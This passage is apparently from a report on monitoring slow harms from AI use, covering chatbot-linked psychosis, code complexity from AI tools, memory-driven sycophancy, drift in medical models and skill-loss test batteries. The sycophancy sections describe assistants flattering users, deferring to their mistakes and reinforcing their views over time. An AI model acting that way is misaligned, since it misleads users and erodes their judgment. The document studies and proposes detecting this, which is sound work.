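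The Vanderbilt cases most clearly suggest that warning signs often come first. In 64% of them, the chatbot worsened symptoms the patient already had, and it rarely set off new ones. The existing symptoms were signs of a developing illness, though, not of too much chatbot use. Most of the patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, so many may not have known what was happening. Psychiatrists already look for the milder symptoms that can precede a first episode, and *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites research in which psychotherapy at that stage substantially reduced the chance of full psychosis. An early warning would therefore be more useful here than in many cisplatin patients, because psychotherapy doesn't weaken another treatment, whereas lowering a cisplatin dose can weaken the treatment of the cancer.

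A questionnaire for users could miss those who most need help, because people in the middle of a delusion are unlikely to describe it as one. Reports from relatives and friends mentioned loss of insight, meaning that the person did not recognise they were ill, 38 percentage points more often than first-hand reports did, although relatives may have reported more severe cases.

It is also uncertain whether the danger grows with exposure. A year of use before the report suggests a slow process, but most harms with a reported start date began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations and released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. More people were using chatbots by then, which may explain part of the increase. But if a product change triggered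 many of these cases, a person could be at risk soon after an update, however long they had used the chatbot.

Some of the damage is permanent. Morrin's reports include lost jobs, broken relationships and four deaths by suicide. Only eight reports included a recovery, but many did not include the person's outcome, so the true recovery rate is probably higher. Early detection could matter a great deal to the few people affected, even though most users' loneliness seems to ease when they stop.

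Those few are hard to find. Suppose a test caught 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 patients like those at Vanderbilt, about 13 would have psychosis linked to a chatbot. The test would flag about ten of them and about 5,000 other patients, roughly 500 false alarms for each real case. If the true rate were ten times as high, there would still be about 50 false alarms for each real case. Julia Sheffield of the Vanderbilt team recommends asking patients who already have early symptoms how they use AI. This would reach a much smaller group in which the risk is far higher.

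## Checking deployed systems and their output for faults that build up

AI systems and the work they produce are easier to test than people. Testing people takes up their time, and those most at risk may be the hardest to reach, whereas an engineer can copy a program, a conversation or a medical model and test the copy as often as necessary. Baselines are also easier to get, because old versions of a program usually stay on file and an assistant can answer the same question with its memory switched off. The same four questions apply as for harms in users: whether the fault grows with use, whether people are aware of it, whether it shows early signs and whether it can be reversed.

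### Software written with AI

Programmers keep adding features to a program, and each addition is harder if the existing code is tangled. Tools such as SonarQube automatically measure how tangled code is. SonarQube's complexity score rises with nested conditions and other structures that make code hard to follow. The tool also flags possible errors and security weaknesses.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied these measures to 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. They compared changes after adoption with changes over the same months in 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted it. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, did the same for coding agents, separating projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from those that already used an AI editor.

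| Change relative to similar projects | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted it | 806 | 401 | 117 |
| Lines of code added, on average | +29% | +77% | −6% (could be chance) |
| Lines of code added, later months | No clear gain after two months | Still at least 49% higher after six months | About 61% lower after six months |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
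| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (could be chance) |

In the Cursor projects, complexity rose and stayed high, while the gain in speed disappeared after two months. The added complexity probably explains only part of that slowdown. Estimates by He and colleagues imply that doubling a project's complexity would cut the code added the next month by about 39%. (The paper gives 64.5%, apparently because of a slip in converting from logarithms.) The 42% rise in complexity after adoption would cut added code by about 22%, far too little to cancel the first month's gain, when projects added several times as much code as usual. He and colleagues suspect that many developers also grew frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

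In the agent data, complexity looks like an even weaker early sign of slower work. Where the agent was the first AI tool, complexity was 21% higher in the month of adoption and about 49% higher five months later, yet these projects kept adding code faster than their comparison group. Complexity rose by a similar amount in projects that had already adopted an AI editor, but their output eventually fell. In these projects, complexity was also elevated two months before they adopted the agent, so the agent can't have caused all of the rise. A manager who saw only the complexity score could not have told which group a project belonged to.

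Part of the increase comes from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for each project's size and pace of work, Cursor still raised complexity by about 9% but had no clear effect on warnings. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of 50 long-lived projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. Quality was mostly stable, and after agents arrived the projects had fewer code smells (patterns that make code harder to maintain) relative to their size. The study had no comparison group, and projects that survive that long may be unusually well maintained. Still, it suggests that AI can leave a team with more code to maintain without making each line worse.

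*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents tangle their own code. Agents running on 15 models each had to build a program and then extend it in several stages, without seeing the tests or their earlier conversation. Erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its very complex functions (self-contained blocks of code), rose in 77% of runs. In one run by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages.

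Erosion also rose in 53% of the 473 human-run projects the team examined, but by much less per step than for agents. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because an agent's step was a whole new feature while a human step could be a small edit. Newer models may also do better than those tested.

Telling three of the models to avoid known bad habits lowered erosion by 34 to 58%, but in two of them erosion still increased from the first stage to the last. A test based on a single finished program would have shown the improvement but not this increase.

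Written instructions may help in real projects too. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the projects whose first AI tool was an agent. Complexity rose by 27% where the team had stored instructions for the AI alongside the code, and by 53% where it had not. Teams that write such instructions are probably more careful in other ways, so the instructions may explain only part of the difference.

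Users can't see complexity, and a program can pass its tests while becoming harder to change. SonarQube can check for complexity automatically after every edit. Programmers can then rewrite the worst parts, although they often don't. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked about 465,000 problems AI tools had introduced into public projects and found 22.7% of them still there in the latest version. The share was about the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%), which suggests that people fix most problems early or not at all. AI tools removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about one and a half times as many security problems as they removed.

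### Assistants that remember the user

Many assistants keep notes on each user or reread earlier conversations before they answer. This makes them more useful, but it could also make them more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with or flatter the user.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, making about 90 queries each. The team then asked five models for advice on personal disputes and checked whether each answer found any fault with the person asking. The models answered with no history, with a student's conversations, or with a short profile drawn from those conversations. The profile increased agreeableness by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly, so the problem isn't inevitable.

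Knowing the user explains only part of the effect. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after invented conversations unrelated to any of the students, so any long text before the question may be enough to make some models more agreeable.

How an assistant stores its memories also matters. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models on invented conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. The models deferred to the user's mistake more often when they relied on a memory system than when they had the chat history. Much of the increase came from the step in which software extracts notes from the conversation. A plausible reason is that a note may record the user's belief but leave out the assistant's correction.

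Both experiments show that context can increase agreement, but neither shows agreement building up from week to week. Researchers could test for this by copying a conversation at several points and putting the same question to each copy, out of the user's sight. The same question asked with an empty memory would serve as the baseline. A separate experiment would have to check whether safeguards, such as refusing to help with self-harm, also weaken in long conversations. Jain and colleagues mention a man who became convinced over 300 hours with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new mathematical formula, but a single case can't show when the assistant's behaviour changed or whether the length of the conversation caused the change.

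Users are unlikely to report this fault, because an answer that agrees with them looks like a good one. It is easy to fix by comparison, because conversations don't change the underlying model. Clearing the memory and starting a new chat restores the assistant's original behaviour. The user loses some useful notes, though, and the reset doesn't correct any false beliefs they have picked up.

### Medical models in a changing hospital

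Hospitals use AI models to estimate patients' risks and to look for disease in scans. These models often stay the same after release while the conditions they are used in change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of change, together called drift. The patients or equipment may change, a disease may become more or less common, or the same test results may come to mean something different, for example after doctors adopt new guidelines.

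They cite de Vries and colleagues (2023), who ran a commercial AI system on past mammograms from a British breast-screening programme. After a software upgrade to the X-ray machines, the share of women the AI would have recalled for further tests roughly tripled. The AI needed a different cut-off for each version of the machines' software. The fault appeared with the upgrade rather than growing with use, so a hospital that tested the AI once a year could have missed it for months.

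Dolin and colleagues recommend testing first whether the data have changed and then whether the model has become less accurate. The first test is much quicker. Suppose an AI normally recalls 5% of women and an upgrade raises that to 15%. With a 5% false alarm rate, a hospital would have about an 80% chance of detecting the change after only 50 women, before anyone knew which of them had cancer. If instead the recall rate stayed the same but the AI found 80% of cancers rather than 90%, the hospital would need about 70 women with confirmed cancer to have the same chance of detecting the change. It would have to screen about 7,000 women to find that many if one in 100 had cancer.

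The share of patients a model flags is a useful early sign of some faults but not others. It can also raise false alarms, for instance when a clinic starts to see sicker patients and the model correctly flags more of them. Overall accuracy can hide harm to a small group. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% in a tenth of patients and stays the same in the rest, the average drops by only two percentage points. Doctors who rely on their own impressions may not notice a decline until it has harmed patients.

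Engineers can often correct drift by changing the cut-off or retraining the model, but they need data from recent patients with confirmed diagnoses, who are scarce. Dolin and colleagues also warn that a model that updates itself continuously may follow random fluctuations and become less accurate without anyone noticing. Regulation can slow repairs. Manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates when it reviews the device, but *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 reported one.

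Few AI medical devices come with a published plan to look for drift. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public approval summaries of 692 AI devices and found that 62 (9.0%) included a study that would follow the device after release. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, repeat the 9% as a current figure, but it covers devices approved between 1995 and 2023. It may also understate how much monitoring happens, since a manufacturer or hospital can monitor a device without mentioning it in the approval summary.

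Other evidence is also limited. HealthDay (2026) reports a study that found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices, so most hospitals have no measured benefit to use as a baseline. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that many of the reports the FDA collects on harm from AI devices were incomplete, vague or misleading.

### Why a fixed set of questions misses these faults

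The simplest way to monitor a model is to give it the same questions every month. This can reveal that the supplier has changed the model. But an unchanged model will keep getting about the same score even if the conditions it works in have changed. The mammography AI would have done as well as before on a fixed set of old images, even while it was recalling three times as many women.

Fixed questions also miss faults that build up in code and conversations if every test starts from nothing. An agent given an empty folder has no old code to tangle, and an assistant with no memory has no notes to defer to. To find these faults, the tester has to include what has built up, such as the current program, a long conversation or last month's patients.

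Other faults depend on how people respond to the system. If a nurse ignores a correct warning or trusts a wrong one, the model's score stays the same. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* cites a study in Thai clinics that examined how an AI for diabetic eye disease affected patients and nurses' decisions, not just its accuracy. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers watch for drift while hospitals check whether staff use the system safely. Each would then hold only part of the evidence, and the paper acknowledges that organisations often can't easily share data.

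Williams and Scurrell argue that fixed checks before release can't detect harms that build up over months, such as users' dependence or loss of skill. Developers can still find some faults early by simulating long use, as Orlanski's and Jain's teams did. Simulation is less convincing for faults that depend on how people change, because simulated users may not change in the same way.

### When a repair comes too late

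Unlike lost hearing, most of these faults are reversible even when an engineer finds them late. The engineer can restore an earlier version of a program, clear an assistant's memory or correct a model's cut-off, then rerun the test to confirm the repair. Early detection therefore matters less for the system itself, but it can matter a great deal for people who act on its output before the fault is found.

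If an AI starts to find 80% of cancers instead of 90%, a clinic that screens 1,000 women a month would need about seven months to detect the fall. By then the AI would have missed about seven additional cancers. Engineers might fix the model within days. The clinic could then run the repaired model on the stored scans and call some of the women back, but any missed cancers would have had up to seven months to grow.

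Code becomes harder to repair once other programs depend on it, because fixing one fault can break something elsewhere. Going back to an old version also discards every feature added since. Neither repair can undo damage that has already happened outside the program. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* describes a Microsoft project in which GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, added a database query that an attacker could have hijacked. The flaw stayed in the code for several weeks before a programmer removed it. If someone had used it to steal data, rewriting the query would not have undone the theft.

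## Designing an early-warning battery for AI use

Employers that adopt AI usually track productivity, job satisfaction and staff turnover. According to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), they rarely check whether their staff's own competence is rising or falling. An early-warning battery would check this with a fixed set of sensitive tests, repeated on the same people as their exposure to AI grows. The designer has to name the harm, choose an early sign of it, take a baseline and define what counts as a significant shift. The battery also needs a testing schedule, a way to confirm a shift, a planned response, and further tests after people stop using the AI.

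Three proposals from 2026 cover most of what an early-warning battery for AI use would need. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, plan tests for people who check work alongside an automated system. Trattner (2026) proposes a way to test fact-checkers after their AI assistance ends. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, discuss how to track the emotional and social effects of chatbots. All three are plans, so no one yet knows whether a battery built from them would prevent any harm.

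### Naming the harm

"Loss of skill" is too vague to test. Gan and Gan ask an organisation to specify which errors its staff must catch, how quickly, and what information they would still have if the AI failed. For a colonoscopy clinic, the harm might be that doctors working without AI miss more polyps (growths on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or larger. The test should also resemble the situation in which people would need the skill. If the AI fails because the hospital has bought a new camera, the doctors will also be looking at unfamiliar images, so a test on familiar ones will overestimate how well they would cope.

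Staff may also stop catching the AI's mistakes while it is running, and detecting this requires a separate test with the AI on. In an example based on Gan and Gan's figures, reviewers alone catch 50% of errors and the AI alone catches 80%, with each wrongly flagging 5% of sound work. If their evidence is independent and the reviewers combine it well, together they should catch about 91%. If they catch only 80%, the reviewers are adding nothing, perhaps because they defer to the AI or miss the same errors it does. A test with the AI off could not reveal this, because the reviewers would still catch 50%.

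### A sensitive range for skills

Audiologists look for drug damage near the highest pitches a patient can hear. An equivalent test of a skill would use tasks at the edge of what each person can do unaided, such as detecting polyps that a particular doctor finds about 70% of the time.

Part of the case for these tasks is arithmetic. Suppose a doctor's ability to recognise polyps, measured on a bell-curve scale, drops by half a standard deviation for every kind of polyp. The table shows what would happen on three tests, each with 60 video clips and one polyp in each clip.

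| Difficulty of the clips | Found before | Found after | Fall | Smallest fall that stands out from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 94% | 4 points | 5 points |
| At the edge of the doctor's ability | 70% | 51% | 19 points | 16 points |
| Very hard | 10% | 4% | 6 points | 11 points |

Only a test using polyps at the edge of the doctor's ability would detect the loss, because the doctor finds nearly all the easy polyps and misses nearly all the very hard ones both before and after the loss.

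It is only a hypothesis that people lose the hardest tasks first and easier ones later, the way ear damage spreads from high pitches to low, since no such order is known for skills. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, suggests that people who stop practising lose fluency and depth while keeping some basic knowledge, but this is theory. Gan and Gan cite a review in which unused skills faded faster for mental tasks and tasks requiring accuracy than for physical ones, but this doesn't show which part of a single skill goes first. A doctor might even start by missing easy polyps, for instance by no longer looking carefully at parts of the picture that seem normal. A first battery should therefore include some easy clips too, so researchers can see which scores drop first.

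If a test is too hard, a doctor's score has little room to fall. In *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, Ahmad, Mazomenos and colleagues (2023) tested seven trainees and four medical students on 34 short clips containing 39 polyps that expert doctors had almost missed. The trainees found 30% of the polyps and the students found only 15%. The tester should use one set of clips to find each doctor's level and a new set at that level for the baseline. If the tester instead kept only the clips in which the doctor had just managed to find a polyp, some of those finds would be lucky guesses, and the next score would probably fall even if the doctor's skill had not changed.

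A clip test measures whether doctors recognise a polyp on the screen. Beginners have trouble with this. In a study by Ahmad and colleagues, trainees viewing still pictures had looked directly at 73% of the polyps they failed to mark. But the test can't show whether a doctor would have steered the camera to the right place, so someone who inspects less of the bowel after using AI could keep a perfect score.

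The test also needs clips without polyps, because a doctor can find more polyps just by marking more clips. Suppose she marks 70% of the polyps and wrongly marks 10% of the clean clips, and a year later the figures are 80% and 30%. Gan and Gan use a standard measure of how well someone tells the two kinds of clip apart, called d′ ("d-prime"), which converts both percentages to positions on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other. Here d′ falls from 1.81 to 1.37, so she has become worse at telling the clips apart even though she finds more polyps. If she had instead marked 60% of the polyps and 5% of the clean clips, d′ would be 1.90, so she would have become more cautious without losing any ability.

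### Baselines when most people already use AI

An employer can get a baseline by testing new hires before giving them access to AI at work. But graduates may have used AI throughout their studies, which may have already lowered their baseline. New hires are also still learning, so the employer would need to compare their later scores with those of similar hires working without AI, as well as with their own baseline.

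When an organisation introduces a new tool, Gan and Gan recommend giving it to teams in random order. Suppose a hospital with four clinics tests every doctor and then introduces an AI in one clinic every six months. The clinics still waiting serve as a comparison group. After 18 months all four clinics have the AI and no comparison group remains, so a loss of skill that takes three years to develop would be hard to separate from other changes over those years. The comparison would also be weaker if doctors in the waiting clinics used the same kind of AI at another hospital.

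People who already use AI could stop for a while and then take the test. If their scores rise during the break, AI use was probably lowering them, but the test would miss any loss that doesn't recover within the break. Many people also refuse to stop. METR found that a growing share of software developers would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. One developer who took part completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR is considering shorter and possibly better-paid experiments, and studies in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. Short tests with fixed tasks would also suit a battery, because participants couldn't withhold the work they least want to do without AI.

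If none of this is possible, today's score has to be the baseline, and later tests can detect only further loss. Comparing someone's scores with and without AI on the same day can't replace an earlier baseline. If a doctor finds 85% of polyps with AI and 70% without it, the 15-point gap is what the AI adds. Trattner warns against reading such a gap as lost skill. A better AI could widen it to 25 points while the doctor's own ability stayed the same.

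### Comparison groups and practice effects

People often do better the second time they take a test. In a trial reported in *Use of a short educational video*, 117 endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) classified the shapes of polyps twice with no teaching in between, and their accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Some of that gain may be regression to the mean, since the researchers had excluded anyone who scored 80% or more the first time, including people who were lucky. A gain of that size would hide more than half of a real four-point loss. A comparison group that takes the same tests without using AI shows how large a gain to expect.

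Taking the tests is also unaided practice, so someone tested every month might keep a skill that untested colleagues lose. That is good for the person tested, but their scores would understate the loss among everyone else. Trattner suggests randomly leaving some participants out of an intermediate test and comparing the two groups at the end.

Each test needs new clips, which may be harder than the old ones. If clip difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difficulty of two random sets of 60 will typically differ by nearly 4 points. Testing more doctors doesn't reduce this error, because the harder set lowers everyone's score. Giving half of the doctors the second set first cancels most of it.

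### How large a fall a clinic can detect

The simplest way to monitor endoscopists would be to count how often each one finds an adenoma when working without AI. In the Polish clinics, this rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI arrived. The number of colonoscopies needed in each period to detect such a fall in one doctor is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. As in the formula for hearing tests, 1.96 sets a 5% false alarm rate. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With the Polish rates,

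n = 7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 820

This assumes that colonoscopies are independent and that the mix of patients stays the same. The counts in *Augmentation or erosion?* work out to about 42 colonoscopies per Polish doctor in three months, and at that pace the baseline alone would take about five years. With 42 colonoscopies in each period, one doctor's rate would have to fall from 28.4% to about 6% for the clinic to have an 80% chance of noticing. All 19 doctors together did enough colonoscopies for a roughly 75% chance of detecting the six-point fall.

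The Norwegian study shows how easily an individual result could mislead. One experienced doctor's detection rate for larger polyps fell from 36.1% of 216 colonoscopies to 28.5% of 260, a bigger drop than the Polish average. Chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 8% of the time, so you would expect about one such result among 13 doctors. Even the groups were small. Pedersen and colleagues originally planned 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the formula above gives about 1,370.

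A test made up mostly of difficult cases is faster than an audit of routine work. British breast screening already has one, called PERFORMS. Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part, and a new set of 60 cases is available twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*). In the ten sets studied in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025), 27% of the breasts had cancer. In ordinary screening in rich countries, only about 8 to 15 women in a thousand have cancer, so an audit can take several years to classify one reader, according to *Look how far we have come*.

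Suppose a clinic gives its endoscopists a similar test of 60 clips, and a typical doctor gets 70% right. Chance variation follows from the number of clips:

- standard error of one score: √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60) = 5.9 points
- standard error of the difference between two scores: 5.9 × √2 = 8.4 points
- smallest fall that stands out from chance: 1.96 × 8.4 = 16 points

Averaging over 20 doctors divides the last figure by √20, which gives about 4 points. Comparing them with 20 doctors who work without AI raises it to about 5, because the second group's average also varies by chance.

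| | One doctor | Average of 20 doctors | 20 with AI against 20 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fall that stands out from chance | 16 points | 4 points | 5 points |
| Fall with an 80% chance of detection | 23 points | 5 points | 7 points |

The two rows differ because a doctor who has really lost 16 points is as likely to be lucky as unlucky on the second test, so has only about an even chance of crossing the line. The figures also assume that answers to different clips are independent, both sets are equally hard, and practice doesn't improve scores.

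A clip is no more informative than a colonoscopy, but it is much quicker, at around ten seconds in Ahmad's set. To detect a fall from 70% to 64% in a single doctor, a clinic would need about 960 clips in each period. It could use fewer if the same loss of ability produced a larger fall on difficult clips than in routine work, as the earlier arithmetic suggests it would.

Scoring false flags as well makes individual results even less certain. Gan and Gan calculate the precision of a test with 100 cases that contain an error and 100 that don't. With that precision, if a reviewer catches 50% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound cases, the catch rate would have to fall to about 24% for the drop to stand out from chance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, so adding more of those reduces it most.

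A clinic should therefore rely mainly on the group average to judge whether AI is affecting its doctors, and use one doctor's score only as a reason to test again. The average can hide large losses in a few doctors, because it falls by the same amount whether four doctors lose 20 points each or all 20 lose 4. The clinic can detect this by checking whether individual changes vary more than chance predicts (a standard deviation of 8.4 points), as they should if some doctors have changed much more than others.

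It is also uncertain how well such scores reflect everyday work. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, compared the PERFORMS scores of 447 readers with their real screening results. Readers who did poorly in real screening, both at finding cancers and at clearing healthy women, had lower scores than those who found many cancers. The team had sorted readers into four groups by their real results, but I calculate from its statistics that these groups account for only about 4% of the variation in scores.

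In another study, *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, readers who were better at spotting cancers in a test tended to improve more in real screening (a correlation of 0.69 among 41 readers). Readers who scored lower on healthy cases also tended to improve more (−0.53), so some may have found more cancers simply by recalling more women. An early-warning test needs evidence that a fall in a person's score predicts a fall in their real detection rate, which neither study examined.

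### What to log and when to test

A cisplatin dose is a single number, but exposure to AI has several parts. For skills, the harm probably comes from missed practice, so a log of AI use isn't enough. If two doctors each did 50 colonoscopies with AI in a quarter, and one also did 150 without it, their logs of AI use would be identical even though only one was practising without it. Gan and Gan recommend recording the practice people get, rather than their job titles or course attendance.

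The log should separate requests for hints from requests for answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, requests for answers were associated with worse unaided scores. Hours of use can be misleading, since METR found that developers often work on something else while an AI agent is running. The log should also record which version of the product people used and when it changed.

For chatbots, Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording elapsed time as well as the number of messages. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be exploring the subject, while ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations could point to a lasting problem, though the amount of text might be the same.

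Tests can then follow exposure, as hearing tests follow cisplatin doses. An endoscopist might be tested after every 100 colonoscopies with AI, and at least every six months. Nobody knows how fast such skills fade, so the first groups would need more frequent tests. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) proposes estimating the rate from repeated tasks done without AI, comparing periods when workers relied heavily on AI with periods when they were more involved.

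The schedule must also leave time to act, so the alarm has to go off before staff fall to the minimum skill level. Suppose unaided skill shrinks by 10% a month and new training takes four months to help. Staff who just meet the required level today will fall to 90%, 81% and then 73% of it before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate that staff would have to start about 37% above the minimum to stay good enough throughout.

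Good results with the AI on are no reason to test less often. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that choose how much practice to pay for. With the best automated checker, an organisation caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but it had stopped routine practice and caught only 21.5% when the checker first failed. With a weaker checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. These results are simulated, but they give a reason to test again soon after a major improvement in the AI.

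### Confirming a shift and acting on it

If a doctor's score falls below the limit, the clinic should repeat the test on another day with new clips and ask about tiredness, workload and changes in equipment. The clinic should also give two baseline tests, in case the first score is high by chance. When the group average falls, the clinic should check whether the comparison group's average fell too.

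Related measures can help, but they need careful interpretation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that in the Polish study neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, and finds this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is a fair reason for doubt, but advanced growths are less common than adenomas in general, so a study of this size could easily have missed a decline in them.

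Someone must be responsible for acting on the results, or the battery will fail as many hearing programmes do. *When AI performs, what remains?* proposes that human resources, management and the business departments share this duty. A single named person would be safer, because departments that share the duty could each assume that another was acting.

The most direct response is to restore practice. Gan and Gan report that American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. A clinic could likewise require a minimum number of colonoscopies without AI. Where practice on recorded cases works as well, the clinic could require that instead, since it puts no patient at risk.

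Another response is to change how people use the AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on how much of their thinking they were handing over to an AI assistant later scored close to, but no higher than, people who had never had the assistant. Teaching can also work quickly. In the polyp classification trial, endoscopists who watched a short video improved by 12 points, compared with 2.3 for those who only retook the test. But coaching that closely matches the test may raise scores more than it helps patients, so the clinic should also track the group's real detection rate.

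### Testing again after use stops

A test on the first day without AI shows how a doctor would cope if the system failed, but not whether any loss of skill will last. Trattner recommends waiting 7 to 14 days before testing what people have retained, and testing again later if they use AI repeatedly at work or in education. If a doctor scores 70% at baseline, 45% on the first day without AI and 70% two weeks later, the loss was probably temporary, but patients examined on that first day still faced a higher risk of a missed polyp.

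The Norwegian averages could have hidden a brief decline of this kind. To find one, a clinic should analyse the first days separately and pool results from many doctors, because each does only a few colonoscopies in that time. A doctor who recovers may have needed only a short adjustment, or may have relearned the skill through practice. Comparing doctors who return to work at once with doctors who take a break first would help to distinguish these explanations.

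### Three trial designs

For emotional dependence, Mitchell and colleagues list existing questionnaires on loneliness and social contact, and newer ones on compulsive chatbot use and attachment to a chatbot. Software could instead estimate these things from what users write, but it would have to read private conversations. The team also considers such estimates weak, partly because people may not mention what is troubling them.

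No single kind of study is enough to develop these tests. Randomised trials can show what a chatbot causes, but people drop out and may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Records of ordinary use avoid the effect of being watched but can't establish cause. Simulated users let researchers study dangerous conversations without harming anyone, but they tend to become unrealistic over long periods. It would be sensible to look for an early sign in a trial first, then check whether it predicts harm in ordinary use.

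The table applies the steps to a skill, a harm to users and a fault in an AI system. Its intervals and cut-offs are untested starting points for a pilot study.

| | Endoscopists losing skill | Users becoming dependent on a chatbot | An assistant with memory agreeing too readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sign | Missing more polyps at the edge of their ability | Enjoying the chatbot less but wanting it more, and seeing fewer people | Accepting more of the user's mistakes than it would with an empty memory |
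| Test | 60 new clips without AI, some with no polyp | Short questionnaires and a count of meetings in person | The same 200 questions put to a copy with the memory and a copy without it |
| Interval | Every 100 colonoscopies with AI, and at least every six months | Monthly, and after major product updates | Every 50 conversations, and after every update |
| Shift rule | Group: a fall 5 points larger than in 20 doctors without AI. One doctor: a fall of more than 16 points, confirmed with new clips | Group: worse than a randomly assigned comparison group. One person: about one standard deviation worse, twice in a row | At least 10 points more agreement with mistakes, confirmed with new questions |
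| Response | Practice without AI, and teaching | Two weeks of lighter use, and help from a clinician if sleep or beliefs change | Correct or clear the stored notes, then repeat the test |
| Weakest link | No proof that a falling score predicts missed polyps in patients | No sign yet shown to predict harm, and most changes too small to detect in one person | Test questions may differ from the conversations in which agreement does harm |

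## Choosing between a battery, cheaper monitoring and safer design

A battery takes people's time and money, and someone has to act on the results. It is worth running only if cheaper monitoring would miss the harm and a safer product wouldn't prevent it. Developers already keep records of how people use their systems, and researchers can collect incident reports and complaints. Supporters of long-term testing argue that slow harms leave few traces in any of these.

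### The case for following people over time

Developers often check an AI system one reply at a time. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that this misses harms that depend on a history of use. In their example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, so a reviewer would approve it. But over many conversations, the assistant may learn which explanations this person accepts and keep offering them, until the person finds it harder to consider others. A developer could sample thousands of replies, find none that breaks the rules, and still not know whether the system is safe for daily use.

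This is a good argument against relying on checks of single replies, but it isn't evidence that the harm is common. Li and colleagues present the process as something to test. They cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in which three weeks with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-life conversations. But in Velez's eight-week experiment, covert persuasion barely changed people's opinions.

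*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) makes a moral argument for monitoring. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has power over something important to another person and must use that power in the person's interest. Lange thinks the developer of an assistant that people rely on for months is in a similar position. A user reads one exchange at a time and may not notice a slow change, while the developer can look for it in the records of many users. Lange concludes that developers have a duty to look, and that a developer who could have detected a slow harm and didn't has failed its users, even if nobody could have prevented the harm.

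That goes further than the medical case for screening, which depends on someone being able to act on the result. Lange also wants developers to decide in advance what they will do about a worrying pattern, but probably overestimates what the records contain. They show what people typed and what the AI replied, not whether a doctor now misses polyps without AI or a user has stopped phoning a friend.

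Williams and Scurrell add that using a single baseline for everyone can hide harm. Longer sessions may reflect healthy interest in adults but growing dependence in teenagers. They divide life into six stages and list five factors that could make a user more vulnerable, such as weak self-control or a poor grasp of what the AI is. Four of the five are elevated in people over 65, more than in any other age group, yet most existing protections are for children. They want outside bodies to monitor each age group against its own baseline.

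The proposal is sensible but untested. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that nobody has validated the five factors for AI use. They also point out that age groups differ in upbringing. Today's 70-year-olds didn't grow up with computers, so if they respond differently to chatbots, age may not be the reason.

### What cheaper monitoring can detect

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
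| Software that scans the AI's replies | Risky behaviour by the AI, such as claiming to have feelings | Any effect on the user, including lost skill |
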